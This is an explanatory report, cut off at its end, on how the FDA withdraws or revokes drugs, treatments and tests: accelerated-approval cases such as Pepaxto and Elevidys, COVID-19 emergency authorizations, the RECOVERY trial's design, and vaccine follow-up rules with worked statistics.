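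Pepaxto is a chemotherapy drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. FDA approved it for patients who had already received at least four treatments, because 24% of 97 patients responded, for a median of 4.2 months. Results from the confirmatory trial arrived ten weeks after approval. According to FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024), the trial compared Pepaxto with another myeloma drug, pomalidomide, in 495 patients. The median time to progression or death was 6.9 months on Pepaxto and 4.9 on pomalidomide (p = 0.064), but median survival was 19.7 months on Pepaxto and 25.0 on pomalidomide.

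The manufacturer, Oncopeptides, reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group as having progressed, which brought the p-value down to 0.032. The FDA repeated the analysis under its own rules and got 0.084. Even on the company's figures, patients gained only about two months without progression, and there was no sign that they lived longer.

The death rate in the trial was 10% higher with Pepaxto, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 44% higher, so the trial did not prove that the drug shortens lives. The legal question is whether the company has shown that the drug is safe and effective, so this uncertainty counted against Pepaxto. Peter Marks, the FDA official who decided the appeal, thought the drug might damage patients' bone marrow and leave them less able to tolerate later treatments. This fits the timing of the deaths, since the difference between the groups was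 most noticeable more than 60 days after the last dose.

Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) noted in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* that Pepaxto was the first case under the 2022 procedure. The procedure took seven months, but that figure understates the delay. FDA received the failed trial's results in May 2021, 33 months before it ordered the withdrawal, and the advisory committee voted 14 to 2 against the drug ten months before the procedure began. Pepaxto was not on sale in the United States for most of that time, because Oncopeptides had stopped selling it there in October 2021 at FDA's request. The company also asked FDA to withdraw the approval that month, then changed its mind in January 2022.

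### Ocaliva

The FDA gave obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that in 2024 confirmatory evidence failed to show that it reduced deaths, liver transplants and other serious outcomes. Some patients taking it had also suffered serious liver injuries. The company, Intercept, had one favorable result, from a non-randomized comparison in which patients on the drug did better than untreated patients outside the trial.

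An advisory committee voted that the data did not support full approval, and FDA refused to grant it but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, the agency identified further safety concerns, halted Intercept's trials of the drug and asked the company to withdraw it. Intercept agreed without appealing, and the withdrawal took effect on November 24, according to IntuitionLabs.

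One could argue for waiting to withdraw the drug because patients had few other options and the evidence conflicted. But the harm could become clear before the benefit did. In a trial, an independent board watches for that and can stop treatment. No such board monitors patients who get the drug by prescription, and when they have a liver disease, their doctors may struggle to tell whether the drug or the disease is damaging the liver.

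### Elevidys

In June 2023, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for boys aged 4 and 5 who could still walk. Patients receive it only once, so withdrawing it can protect future patients but not those already treated.

The confirmatory trial measured movement on a 34-point scale. Boys on Elevidys improved by 2.6 points and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up, but the researchers had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from those. Parents and patient groups argued that such gains mattered to them.

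FDA responded to a failed trial by letting more people take Elevidys. On June 20, 2024, it converted the approval and extended it to all patients aged 4 and older who could walk, and it gave a new accelerated approval for those who could not, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys*. Patients who can't walk are less likely to benefit and more likely to be harmed, BioCentury's *FDA’s label changes to Sarepta’s Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025) reported.

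Patients treated with Sarepta's gene therapies then died of acute liver failure. In June 2025, Sarepta suspended shipments of Elevidys for patients who could not walk. On July 18, after a third death, FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. BioWorld reported that the third patient had taken a different Sarepta gene therapy that uses the same virus to carry the gene. Sarepta at first refused FDA's request, then paused shipments. Families campaigned to get the treatment back. FDA soon let the company resume shipments for patients who could walk.

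FDA had not used the formal withdrawal procedure. That procedure applies to accelerated approvals, and the agency had already replaced the accelerated approval for patients who could walk with a traditional one. An informal request was faster, but it gave families and doctors little warning and no chance to comment.

In November 2025, FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent type, about liver failure to the Elevidys label and removed patients who can't walk from the label (Debbarma, 2025, *FDA approves Sarepta's updated Elevidys label for DMD*). The accelerated approval for those patients formally ended on January 12, 2026, less than 19 months after FDA granted it. The restriction was still in place in the second quarter of 2026, when Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported that total revenue had fallen by a third from a year earlier, mainly because it sold less Elevidys.

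Patients who can't walk may yet get the drug back. Sarepta plans to report by the end of 2026 on whether the immune-suppressing drug rapamycin makes treatment safer for them, according to BioSpace. ENVISION, a phase 3 trial that includes them, should have results in 2027, Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta* reported. (It is unrelated to Biogen's abandoned aducanumab trial of the same name.) For patients who can walk, Sarepta has released three-year results that compare treated boys with similar untreated boys from other studies. The company matched them on age, steroid use and starting ability, but could not match them on unrecorded factors.

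### Why removal takes so long

A failed trial often leaves it unclear whether a drug works, and FDA sometimes responds by asking for another trial. In 2023, FDA refused full approval to the lung cancer drug sotorasib (Lumakras) but kept it on the market and gave the company until February 2028 to finish a new study. By then, sotorasib will have been on sale for more than six years without confirmation of its benefit. Medicaid may spend about $140 million on it in that time, according to *Medicaid Evidence and Review of Cost Initiative (MERCI)*, from the Center for Evidence-based Policy, a research group that advises state governments.

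Patients who believe that a drug helped them also make it harder for regulators to withdraw it. At the Makena hearing, some women said the injections had helped them, but they could not know what would have happened without the drug. Suppose that 80 of every 100 women in their position would carry to term anyway. If all 100 took a drug that did nothing, 80 would have good reason to think it had worked. Regulators will hear from many of these women, but the few whom a better drug would have helped cannot know who they are.

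Companies have a financial reason to appeal even when they expect to lose, because they can usually keep selling the drug during the appeal. Medicaid spent about $355 million on brand-name Makena from 2019 through 2021, or roughly $10 million a month, according to the Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025). At least 66,000 women on Medicaid received Makena or a generic version in those years.

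Insurers could in principle limit the harm by refusing to pay for the drug, as Medicare largely did for aducanumab. But state Medicaid programs generally have to cover drugs that FDA has approved. Private insurers have more freedom, yet they kept covering Makena without restrictions after the trial failed, according to Citeline's *Makena’s Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure*. They may have done so because they had no alternative treatment to offer. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center suggested that insurers may also have been following FDA, which had left the drug on the market.

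### When a slow decision is worth the wait

Kaltenboeck and colleagues found some support for slow withdrawals among the drug companies, insurers, patient groups and experts they interviewed. In their 2021 study, many people thought companies could easily abuse FDA's flexibility. In the new interviews, people saw that flexibility as a drawback worth accepting when results are ambiguous. A slow procedure gives patients and doctors time to comment and to plan for losing a drug, which families did not have when FDA tried to stop Elevidys. But the study had only 15 interviews, and some interviewees worked for companies that benefit from delay.

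Regulators also risk withdrawing a drug that works. Suppose a failed trial leaves a 30% chance that a drug is effective. If it works, it prevents 10 deaths a year, and its side effects cause 2 deaths a year whether or not it works. Keeping it on sale prevents a net 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 death a year on average. If the chance is only 10%, keeping it on sale causes a net 1 death a year on average. When the expected benefit and harm are this close, new evidence could easily change the right decision, so waiting for it can make sense.

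Covis cited the lung cancer pill gefitinib as a precedent. FDA had let its maker keep selling it after a confirmatory trial failed, and the drug turned out to shrink tumors and delay progression in patients with an EGFR mutation. Doctors can test for that mutation, but Covis had no comparable way to identify women whom Makena would help.

Waiting for more evidence is also useful only if someone can collect it in a reasonable time. FDA's reviewers estimated that another Makena trial would take at least ten years. Covis argued that women would be more willing to join a trial if the drug stayed on the market, and one committee member agreed that withdrawal would make recruitment very difficult. But the committee's patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a trial while Makena was on sale, she "would find a way to get it" rather than risk a placebo.

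FDA can also give a company time to argue without leaving patients exposed to the drug. Oncopeptides had already stopped selling Pepaxto when it appealed, so the seven months FDA took to decide put no new patients at risk. Makena, however, stayed on sale for all 30 months of its dispute.

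## Emergency authorization of COVID-19 treatments and tests

In June 2020, FDA ended its emergency authorization of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, the same day it received a request to do so. By contrast, FDA took 30 months to order Makena off the market. The law lets FDA revoke an emergency authorization without a hearing once a product no longer meets the standard for emergency use. FDA can therefore easily undo a mistaken authorization once someone has shown that it was a mistake, which for COVID-19 treatments usually required a randomized trial.

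### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, FDA authorized doctors to give hydroxychloroquine and the closely related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile to patients hospitalized with COVID-19. It covered only patients for whom joining a clinical trial was impossible or impractical. BARDA, a federal agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies, had requested the authorization.

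FDA had little evidence that the drugs worked against COVID-19. They blocked the virus in laboratory dishes, and two small studies suggested that patients who took them cleared it faster. The agency reasoned that a fall in the amount of virus might predict a benefit to patients, so it relied on a surrogate as well as on weak data. It also knew the drugs' side effects from decades of use. Doctors were already prescribing them so widely for COVID-19 that supplies for approved uses, such as lupus, were under strain.

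The table compares that evidence with what FDA cited when it revoked the authorization on June 15.

| Question | Evidence on March 28 | Evidence on June 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a safe dose stop the virus? | Laboratory studies suggested that it could | FDA's reviewers calculated that too little of the drug would reach the virus in the lungs |
| Do patients clear the virus faster? | Yes, in a Chinese report on 100 patients with an unspecified control group and a French study of 20 patients without randomization | No difference in a randomized trial of 150 patients |
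| Do fewer patients die? | No reliable evidence | In a British trial, 25.7% died on the drug and 23.5% without it |
| Do US treatment guidelines recommend it? | No national guidelines existed | No, except in a clinical trial |

Some of this evidence could have come sooner. FDA's pharmacologists reached their conclusion about the dose mainly by reexamining the publications the agency had relied on in March. Those papers had compared the wrong concentrations, and a dose high enough to work would have been too toxic. *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019* reported on 150 patients who were in Chinese hospitals in February, before the US authorization, but the results did not appear in a journal until May.

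The authorization itself produced almost no useful evidence. FDA made doctors responsible for reporting what happened to each patient. By late May, the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of treatment to state and local authorities, and BARDA had received outcomes for 1,763 patients. Nearly a third of them had died, but most had already been severely or critically ill, and there was no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the drug had killed some of them, saved some or done nothing.

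In the final report of the British RECOVERY trial, Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) found that 421 of the 1,561 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days (27.0%), compared with 790 of the 3,155 who received usual care (25.0%). In relative terms, the 95% confidence interval ranged from a 3% lower death rate to a 23% higher one, so the drug might still have saved lives, but fewer than one per 100 patients. Among patients not yet on a ventilator, 30.7% of those assigned to the drug later needed one or died, compared with 26.9% of those who received usual care.

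FDA revoked the authorization ten days after RECOVERY's first announcement and 79 days after granting it. Patients who had already started treatment could finish it if their doctors thought it necessary. Doctors could also keep prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on their own judgment, because it was still approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The revocation was simpler than the disputes over Makena and Pepaxto, partly because BARDA, which had no sales to protect, had requested it.

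### Convalescent plasma

People who recover from COVID-19 have antibodies against the virus in their plasma, the liquid part of blood. Doctors hoped that transfusing this plasma would help patients who had not yet made enough of their own antibodies. In late March 2020, as New York's hospitals filled, the FDA began to receive many requests to treat individual patients with it, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA updates evidence to support the Emergency Use for COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*.

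In April, the Mayo Clinic set up a national program to provide convalescent plasma. By mid-August the program had enrolled more than 90,000 patients, with no untreated control group. Its main purpose was to give patients access to the treatment, and it collected little data so that hospitals could join quickly. FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* (2020) acknowledges that the original protocol had no plan for analyzing whether plasma worked.

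Researchers tried to get around this by comparing patients who happened to receive plasma with many antibodies with those whose donated plasma contained few. If antibodies help, the first group should do better. Across all patients, survival after seven days did not differ between the groups. Among patients who were not on a ventilator, 11% of those who got high-antibody plasma died, against 14% of the others. The difference was biggest among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and received plasma within 72 hours of diagnosis, a subgroup the researchers defined after the fact. In that subgroup, 6.3% of those who got high-antibody plasma died, against 11.3% of the others.

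This pattern fits the theory that antibodies help, but it would look the same if high-antibody plasma did nothing and low-antibody plasma did harm. Only two randomized trials had reported results, and both had stopped early and were too small to show whether plasma worked. The Dutch trial had stopped because most patients had plenty of antibodies before the transfusion, which was a reason to doubt that plasma would help hospitalized patients.

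The FDA authorized plasma for hospitalized patients on August 23. Its reviewer concluded that plasma "may be effective" and that randomized trials were still necessary. Both statements were defensible under the law's low standard. But the authorization also covered low-antibody plasma and patients on ventilators, for whom the program's data showed no sign of benefit.

FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, then greatly overstated the evidence. He told a press conference that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with COVID-19, BioPharma Dive reported. Death rates in the program were too low for that to be possible. Patients who received plasma within three days of diagnosis had a seven-day death rate of 8.7%, compared with 11.9% for those treated later. Scientists quoted by CIDRAP pointed out that the difference is about 3 lives per 100 patients.

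The 35% was apparently a relative reduction in deaths in a small subset of patients, according to the Lown Institute's *The convalescent plasma roller coaster*. If deaths fall from 12 to 8 in every 100 patients, for example, the relative reduction is 33%, but only 4 more people survive. PBS's *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (2020) reported that Hahn apologized within two days and called the criticism "entirely justified". Even the corrected figure came from comparing one group of plasma patients with another, so it could not show how many lives plasma had saved.

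Randomized trials with untreated or placebo groups came later. Villa (2021) reviewed them for the FDA in *Clinical Memorandum*. The table shows five of the trials, from largest to smallest.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With plasma | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | 11,558 | Death within 28 days | 24% | 24% |
| CONCOR-1 | 940 | Intubation or death within 30 days | 32.4% | 28.0% |
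| TSUNAMI | 487 | Worse respiratory failure or death within 30 days | 25.5% | 28.0% |
| New York and Rio de Janeiro | 223 | Death within 28 days | 12.6% | 24.6% |
| PennCCP2 | 80 | Death within 28 days | 5% | 26% |

Plasma appears most effective in the two smallest trials, and both results were statistically significant. A small trial can reach significance only if the measured difference is large, so significant results from small trials often exaggerate the true effect. The PennCCP2 researchers suggested a different explanation for their result, which was that they had treated patients earlier and most had no antibodies yet. But RECOVERY, which had many more patients without antibodies, found no significant reduction in deaths among them. If FDA had seen only PennCCP2, it might have concluded that plasma saved one patient in five.

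In February 2021, FDA stopped authorizing low-antibody plasma. That December, 16 months after the original authorization, it restricted plasma to patients with weakened immune systems, who may be unable to make antibodies themselves. The evidence that plasma helped these patients was only suggestive. In REMAP-CAP, a large trial, the estimated probability that they benefited was about 90%, but the trial included only 126 of them.

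FDA licensed plasma for this group in December 2024 and revoked the emergency authorization in August 2025. This time it did so because FDA (2025) judged that the emergency version was no longer needed now that the licensed supply was enough to meet demand, not because the product had failed.

Peter Marks, who ran FDA's center for biological products, later said that the access program had grown larger than the agency expected and that the agency should have pushed harder for randomized trials earlier, according to coverage listed with Pink Sheet's *Analyzing the Evidence For The Convalescent Plasma EUA*. The RECOVERY trial settled the main question with about an eighth as many patients as the American program had enrolled by the time of authorization.

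### Antibody tests

FDA at first went further with antibody tests and did not require authorization at all. These tests look for antibodies in the blood to find out whether a person has had the virus. On March 16, 2020, the agency announced that companies could sell them after checking the accuracy themselves and notifying FDA, if the label said FDA had not reviewed the test. Well over a hundred tests were on the market within weeks. Some were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed that FDA had approved them.

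On May 4, FDA told commercial manufacturers of antibody tests to apply for emergency authorization within ten business days. It also set minimum standards. A test had to detect at least 90% of people with antibodies and give a negative result for at least 95% of people without them. Later that month, the agency published a list of more than two dozen tests that companies should no longer distribute. In June, it revoked the authorization of Chembio's test because the test gave too many wrong results. FDA had authorized it two months earlier.

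Even the new standards allowed many errors. Suppose that 5% of a city's residents have had the virus and 10,000 residents take a test that just meets the standards. The test correctly identifies 450 of the 500 people who have antibodies, but it also gives a positive result to 475 of the 9,500 who don't, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. If the test instead gives a positive result to 10% of people without antibodies, it produces 950 false positives, about two-thirds of all positive results. People who wrongly believed they were immune might have taken more risks.

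FDA had little to gain from skipping the review, because a laboratory can check an antibody test in days using stored blood samples whose antibody status it already knows. Finding out whether a drug saves lives takes weeks of following patients. The National Cancer Institute, a government research agency, began running these antibody test checks for FDA that spring. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that with hindsight the agency would not have let companies sell antibody tests without reviewing them first.

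### Molnupiravir

Plasma and hydroxychloroquine lacked good trials when FDA authorized them, but Merck's antiviral pill molnupiravir had a placebo-controlled trial in unvaccinated adults with mild or moderate COVID-19 and a high risk of getting worse. The main outcome was hospitalization or death within 29 days.

On October 1, 2021, Merck announced that the pill had cut this risk by about half among the first 762 patients. An independent committee had recommended that the company stop recruiting because the results were so good. Merck had already enrolled most of the patients it planned to, so it could keep following them.

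| Patients | Hospitalized or died on molnupiravir | Hospitalized or died on placebo | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | 28 of 385 (7.3%) | 53 of 377 (14.1%) | 48% |
| Full analysis | 48 of 709 (6.8%) | 68 of 699 (9.7%) | 30% |
| Difference between the two | 20 of 324 (6.2%) | 15 of 322 (4.7%) | None; the risk was higher on the drug |

The last row is a subtraction, and it is the most troubling part of the table. Among the patients whose results came in after the interim analysis, those on molnupiravir did slightly worse. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the full analysis still favored the pill, with one death on molnupiravir and nine on placebo. But the benefit had shrunk from about 7 fewer hospitalizations or deaths per 100 patients to 3. (Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate them.)

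The full results, which corrected the earlier ones, reached FDA in time to affect how it authorized molnupiravir. Its advisers voted only 13 to 10 in favor on November 30, and in December the agency authorized the pill for high-risk adults who could not get or take other treatments. A later British trial of about 25,000 people, nearly all of them vaccinated, found that molnupiravir sped recovery but made no difference to hospitalizations and deaths. About 0.8% of each group was hospitalized or died.

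### How RECOVERY got answers in under 90 days

The BMJ reported that RECOVERY's researchers enrolled their first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after writing the protocol. The trial measured deaths rather than a surrogate endpoint, and the researchers announced its results for hydroxychloroquine on June 5, 78 days after the first enrollment, and for the steroid dexamethasone on June 16, after 89 days.

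They saved time by asking very little of busy hospitals. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, describe the main simplifications:

- Patients received a three-page information leaflet, and staff trained themselves in 20 minutes.
- Doctors decided which of the drugs would be suitable for a patient, without special laboratory tests.
- Staff filled in one page when the patient joined and another when the patient left the hospital, died or reached day 28.
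- Researchers obtained further details from National Health Service (NHS) records and national registries, using each patient's NHS number.

The trial also tested several drugs against a single control group. Patients eligible for all four of the original drugs had a one in three chance of receiving usual care alone and a one in six chance of receiving each drug. The researchers estimated that they needed about 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care to have a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. With groups of that size, testing four drugs would take 12,000 patients. Four separate trials, each with a control group as large as its treatment group, would have needed about 21,000 for the same precision.

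UKRI's *Two years on* reports that more than 1,000 patients joined the trial within 15 days of its public announcement on March 23, and that the total reached 10,000 five weeks later. An independent committee looked at the results about every two weeks, while the researchers saw none of them. The committee could alert the researchers only if the evidence was strong enough to change treatment nationally and globally.

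Doctors could not have determined from experience whether dexamethasone helped COVID-19 patients. Many guidelines advised against steroids for the disease, yet up to half of patients in some groups received them. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) found that the drug's effect depended on how ill the patient was.

| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
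|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone saved about 12 of every 100 patients on ventilators and 3 of every 100 on oxygen. It showed no benefit for patients who needed no help with breathing and may have harmed them, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. A doctor who treated 50 patients on oxygen would have had one or two extra survivors and could not have noticed the difference. According to the University of Oxford, the NHS added the drug to its treatment recommendations within four hours of the announcement. The university cites an estimate that the drug may have saved a million lives worldwide in the following nine months.

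RECOVERY had advantages that other trials may lack. Britain has one health service that gives each patient a single number, while American hospitals keep separate records. The researchers chose drugs with good supply and known side effects. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, which would have been a serious weakness if the trial had mainly measured how patients felt, but it mattered much less because the main outcome was death. About a quarter of patients on usual care died within four weeks, so the answer came quickly. No design could have shown in 89 days whether aducanumab slowed a disease that progresses over years.

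### Whether doctors had nothing else to offer

Defenders of the early authorizations usually argue that doctors in the spring of 2020 had no proven treatment and could not let patients die without trying something. Hydroxychloroquine was cheap and familiar, and it seemed promising. FDA authorized it only for patients who could not join a trial, such as those in hospitals that weren't running one. For such a patient in late March, trying the drug was a reasonable risk.

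A harmful treatment could still kill people who would otherwise have lived, since about three-quarters of RECOVERY patients on usual care survived the first 28 days. When no treatment is proven, doctors have a reason to try new drugs, but an equally good reason to compare them with usual care, because nobody knows which patients will do better. In RECOVERY, which made this comparison, two-thirds of the patients eligible for all four drugs received one of them.

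The defense also weakened as large trials became possible. RECOVERY had begun enrolling nine days before FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine. American hospitals had no equivalent ready then, and building one would have taken time. By August, however, they had enrolled 90,000 patients in the plasma program, which shows that they could recruit and treat patients on that scale with simple paperwork. To become a trial, the program would have needed a control group and a record of who died. Some patients and doctors would have refused random assignment, but even if seven in eight had refused, the rest would have made a trial about the size of RECOVERY's.

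The objection to a control group is even weaker when a treatment is scarce. Hospitals in Iran and China ran out of plasma and used the patients who missed out as a comparison group, but those patients may have differed from the treated ones in other ways. If a hospital has enough plasma for only half of its patients, it can choose who gets it by lottery. This is fair and creates a proper control group, and just as many patients get plasma as would have otherwise.

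## COVID-19 vaccines and the two-month follow-up rule

The COVID-19 vaccines had large trials from the start, unlike hydroxychloroquine and plasma, which doctors gave to patients before such trials had tested them. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main study on April 29, 2020, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, and FDA authorized their vaccine on December 11. By then more than 43,000 people had received either the vaccine or a placebo, over ten times as many as in a typical phase 3 trial.

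### What the companies compressed

Pfizer wrote a single protocol for all three phases instead of designing each one after the last. Thirty people took part in phase 1, and by the end of July the company was enrolling volunteers for a combined phase 2 and 3. Manufacturers also began producing doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed, and the US government carried much of the financial risk. Overlapping the phases exposed more volunteers before researchers had finished studying the first ones, but neither shortcut weakened the evidence FDA later reviewed.

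Early production also affected when it made sense to apply. FDAnews' *FDA Releases Tougher Vaccine EUA Guidance Despite White House Holdup* reports that Moncef Slaoui, who co-led the federal vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, said the program had advised companies to consider delaying their applications if they proved efficacy before they had doses on an industrial scale. An authorization without doses would have protected hardly anyone, and it would have given volunteers on placebo a reason to leave the trial.

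The pandemic's high infection rate made the trials faster. Pfizer planned its final efficacy analysis for when its trial reached 164 cases of COVID-19, and the trial had 170 by November 14. At a tenth of the infection rate, it would have taken about ten times as long to reach that number. But a high infection rate does not make side effects appear sooner, so FDA had to decide how long to wait for reactions that might take weeks to emerge.

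### The October 2020 guidance

In guidance published on October 6, 2020, FDA asked companies for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. At least half of the volunteers, in other words, had to be two months past it. Pfizer gave its two doses 21 days apart, so half of its volunteers needed to have had their first injection nearly 12 weeks before the company closed its data. FDA also had other expectations, which Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, summarized for the agency's advisers:

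- The vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases compared with placebo, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.
- A large share of the volunteers, which FDA put at well over 3,000 vaccine recipients, had to be at least a month past their last dose.
- The trial needed enough severe cases, generally five or more on placebo, to reveal whether the vaccine made the disease worse in people who caught it.

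FDA's Peter Marks explained the two-month rule at a conference that week. The harms that worried the agency most, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, tend to appear within about six weeks to two months (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). FDA normally wants safety data on at least 3,000 people. In trials this large, a median follow-up of two months made it very likely that at least 3,000 participants would be past that period. "It's not perfect," Marks said, and he promised continued monitoring after release.

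Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior officials in FDA's vaccine office, added an argument about efficacy in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. The body's early antibody response peaks within about two to four weeks of vaccination, and a trial that stopped then might measure protection that was about to disappear. A serious loss of protection might start to become visible in the second month, so they considered two months the shortest follow-up that could give some confidence that protection would last.

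Krause and Gruber acknowledged that two months of follow-up was short. FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine, and researchers had followed volunteers in two trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix for medians of 3.1 and 3.9 years. The World Health Organization had just proposed three months of efficacy data for emergency use. Krause and Gruber defended two months on the grounds that side effects of past vaccines had usually begun within six weeks, that the pandemic was urgent and that FDA would demand high efficacy. Past experience was the weakest of these grounds, because FDA had never licensed an mRNA vaccine, the type Pfizer and Moderna were testing, and a new technology could have had new side effects.

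### How the White House held up the guidance

Requiring a median of two months of follow-up made it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on November 3. The Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis described the dispute in a 2022 report, drawing on emails, text messages and an interview with Commissioner Hahn. FDA had settled on 60 days over the summer and told the manufacturers informally. When it sent the formal guidance for clearance in September, officials at the White House and the health department objected to the 60 days and suggested changes, but Hahn refused to make them.

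On September 23, President Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. A senior official saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month requirement, according to the Associated Press's *White House blocks FDA guidelines that would slow virus vaccine approval*. On October 6, FDA got around the White House by printing the same criteria, without asking permission, in an appendix to briefing papers for its vaccine advisers. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, then phoned Hahn to say the guidance had been approved.

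The companies already knew what FDA wanted, so the delay probably changed little in their trials. Publication mattered more because it made it harder for FDA to accept shorter follow-up. Once Pfizer had an efficacy result, the rule delayed its application only briefly. Its first interim analysis used data up to November 4, when median follow-up was slightly under two months. With ten more days of data, the median reached two months, and Pfizer applied on November 20.

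Pfizer met the two-month follow-up standard only among the 37,586 volunteers who had enrolled by October 9. In that group, 50.6% of vaccine recipients had been followed for at least two months, compared with 43.9% of those in the whole trial, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020). FDA accepted this because the group was already larger than the 30,000 people Pfizer had first planned to enroll.

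### What the trials found

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| People randomly assigned | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| When researchers began counting cases | 7 days after dose 2 | 14 days after dose 2 |
| Cases on vaccine | 8 | 11 |
| Cases on placebo | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |

In Pfizer's main analysis, 8 of 18,242 people on the vaccine got COVID-19 (0.044%), compared with 162 of 18,379 on placebo (0.88%). Efficacy is 1 minus the ratio of these two risks, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 0.044/0.88, or 95%. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine of the ten people who developed severe COVID-19 after their first dose were on placebo.

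Both vaccines easily exceeded FDA's minimum, but the agency's reviewers said they still did not know how long the Pfizer vaccine's protection would last beyond two months, whether the vaccine stopped people from spreading the virus, how many deaths it would prevent, or what rare side effects it might have. The advisory committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. Some members were uneasy about including 16- and 17-year-olds, because only 138 people that age had received the vaccine in the main safety group.

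### The rule of three

Suppose a harm strikes each vaccinated person with probability p. The chance that it strikes none of n people is (1 − p)^n. If a trial sees no cases, the highest rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

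p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the vaccinated volunteers in Pfizer's main safety group.

| Vaccinated volunteers | Number | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18,801 | 160 per million (1 in 6,300) |
| Followed for at least two months | About 9,500 | 315 per million (1 in 3,200) |
| Aged 16 or 17 | 138 | 21,700 per million (1 in 46) |

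A possible harm to 1 person in 6,300 would hardly matter for a drug that treats dying patients, but among 100 million healthy people it would mean about 16,000 cases. The bound for teenagers is almost uninformative, so FDA assumed they would react much as young adults did.

The rule can also be used in reverse to find how many people must receive a vaccine for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm. The next table gives these numbers for the two best-known serious harms of the COVID-19 vaccines, using rates from *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022).

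| Harm and group | Cases per million doses | Vaccinated people needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting disorder after Janssen, all adults | 3.8 | 790,000 |
| Clotting disorder after Janssen, women aged 30–39 | 10.6 | 280,000 |
| Heart inflammation after second mRNA dose, men aged 18–49 | 13 | 230,000 |
| Heart inflammation after second mRNA dose, women aged 18–49 | 2 | 1,500,000 |

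Seeing a case also doesn't show that the vaccine caused it. In Pfizer's trial, four people on the vaccine and nobody on placebo developed Bell's palsy, a temporary weakness of the face. If the vaccine had no effect, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of all four cases occurring in the vaccine group, and four cases was no more than FDA would expect in that many people without the vaccine. The agency left the question to monitoring after the vaccine's release.

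### Clotting after the Janssen vaccine

FDA authorized a third vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, on February 27, 2021. It used a harmless virus to carry its genetic material and needed only one dose. On April 13, FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six women who had received it developed both clots in the veins that drain the brain and low platelet levels. About 6.8 million doses had been given by then, according to *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*.

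Officials could act on six cases because clots combined with low platelets are so unusual. Platelets help blood to clot, so people with clots in unusual places rarely have too few of them. European doctors had just seen the same pattern after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a related carrier virus. The total number of clots reported in Europe might have been no higher than normal, and doctors recognized the disorder by the low platelets. One man in Janssen's phase 3 trial had also developed it, but a single case was not enough to establish a pattern.

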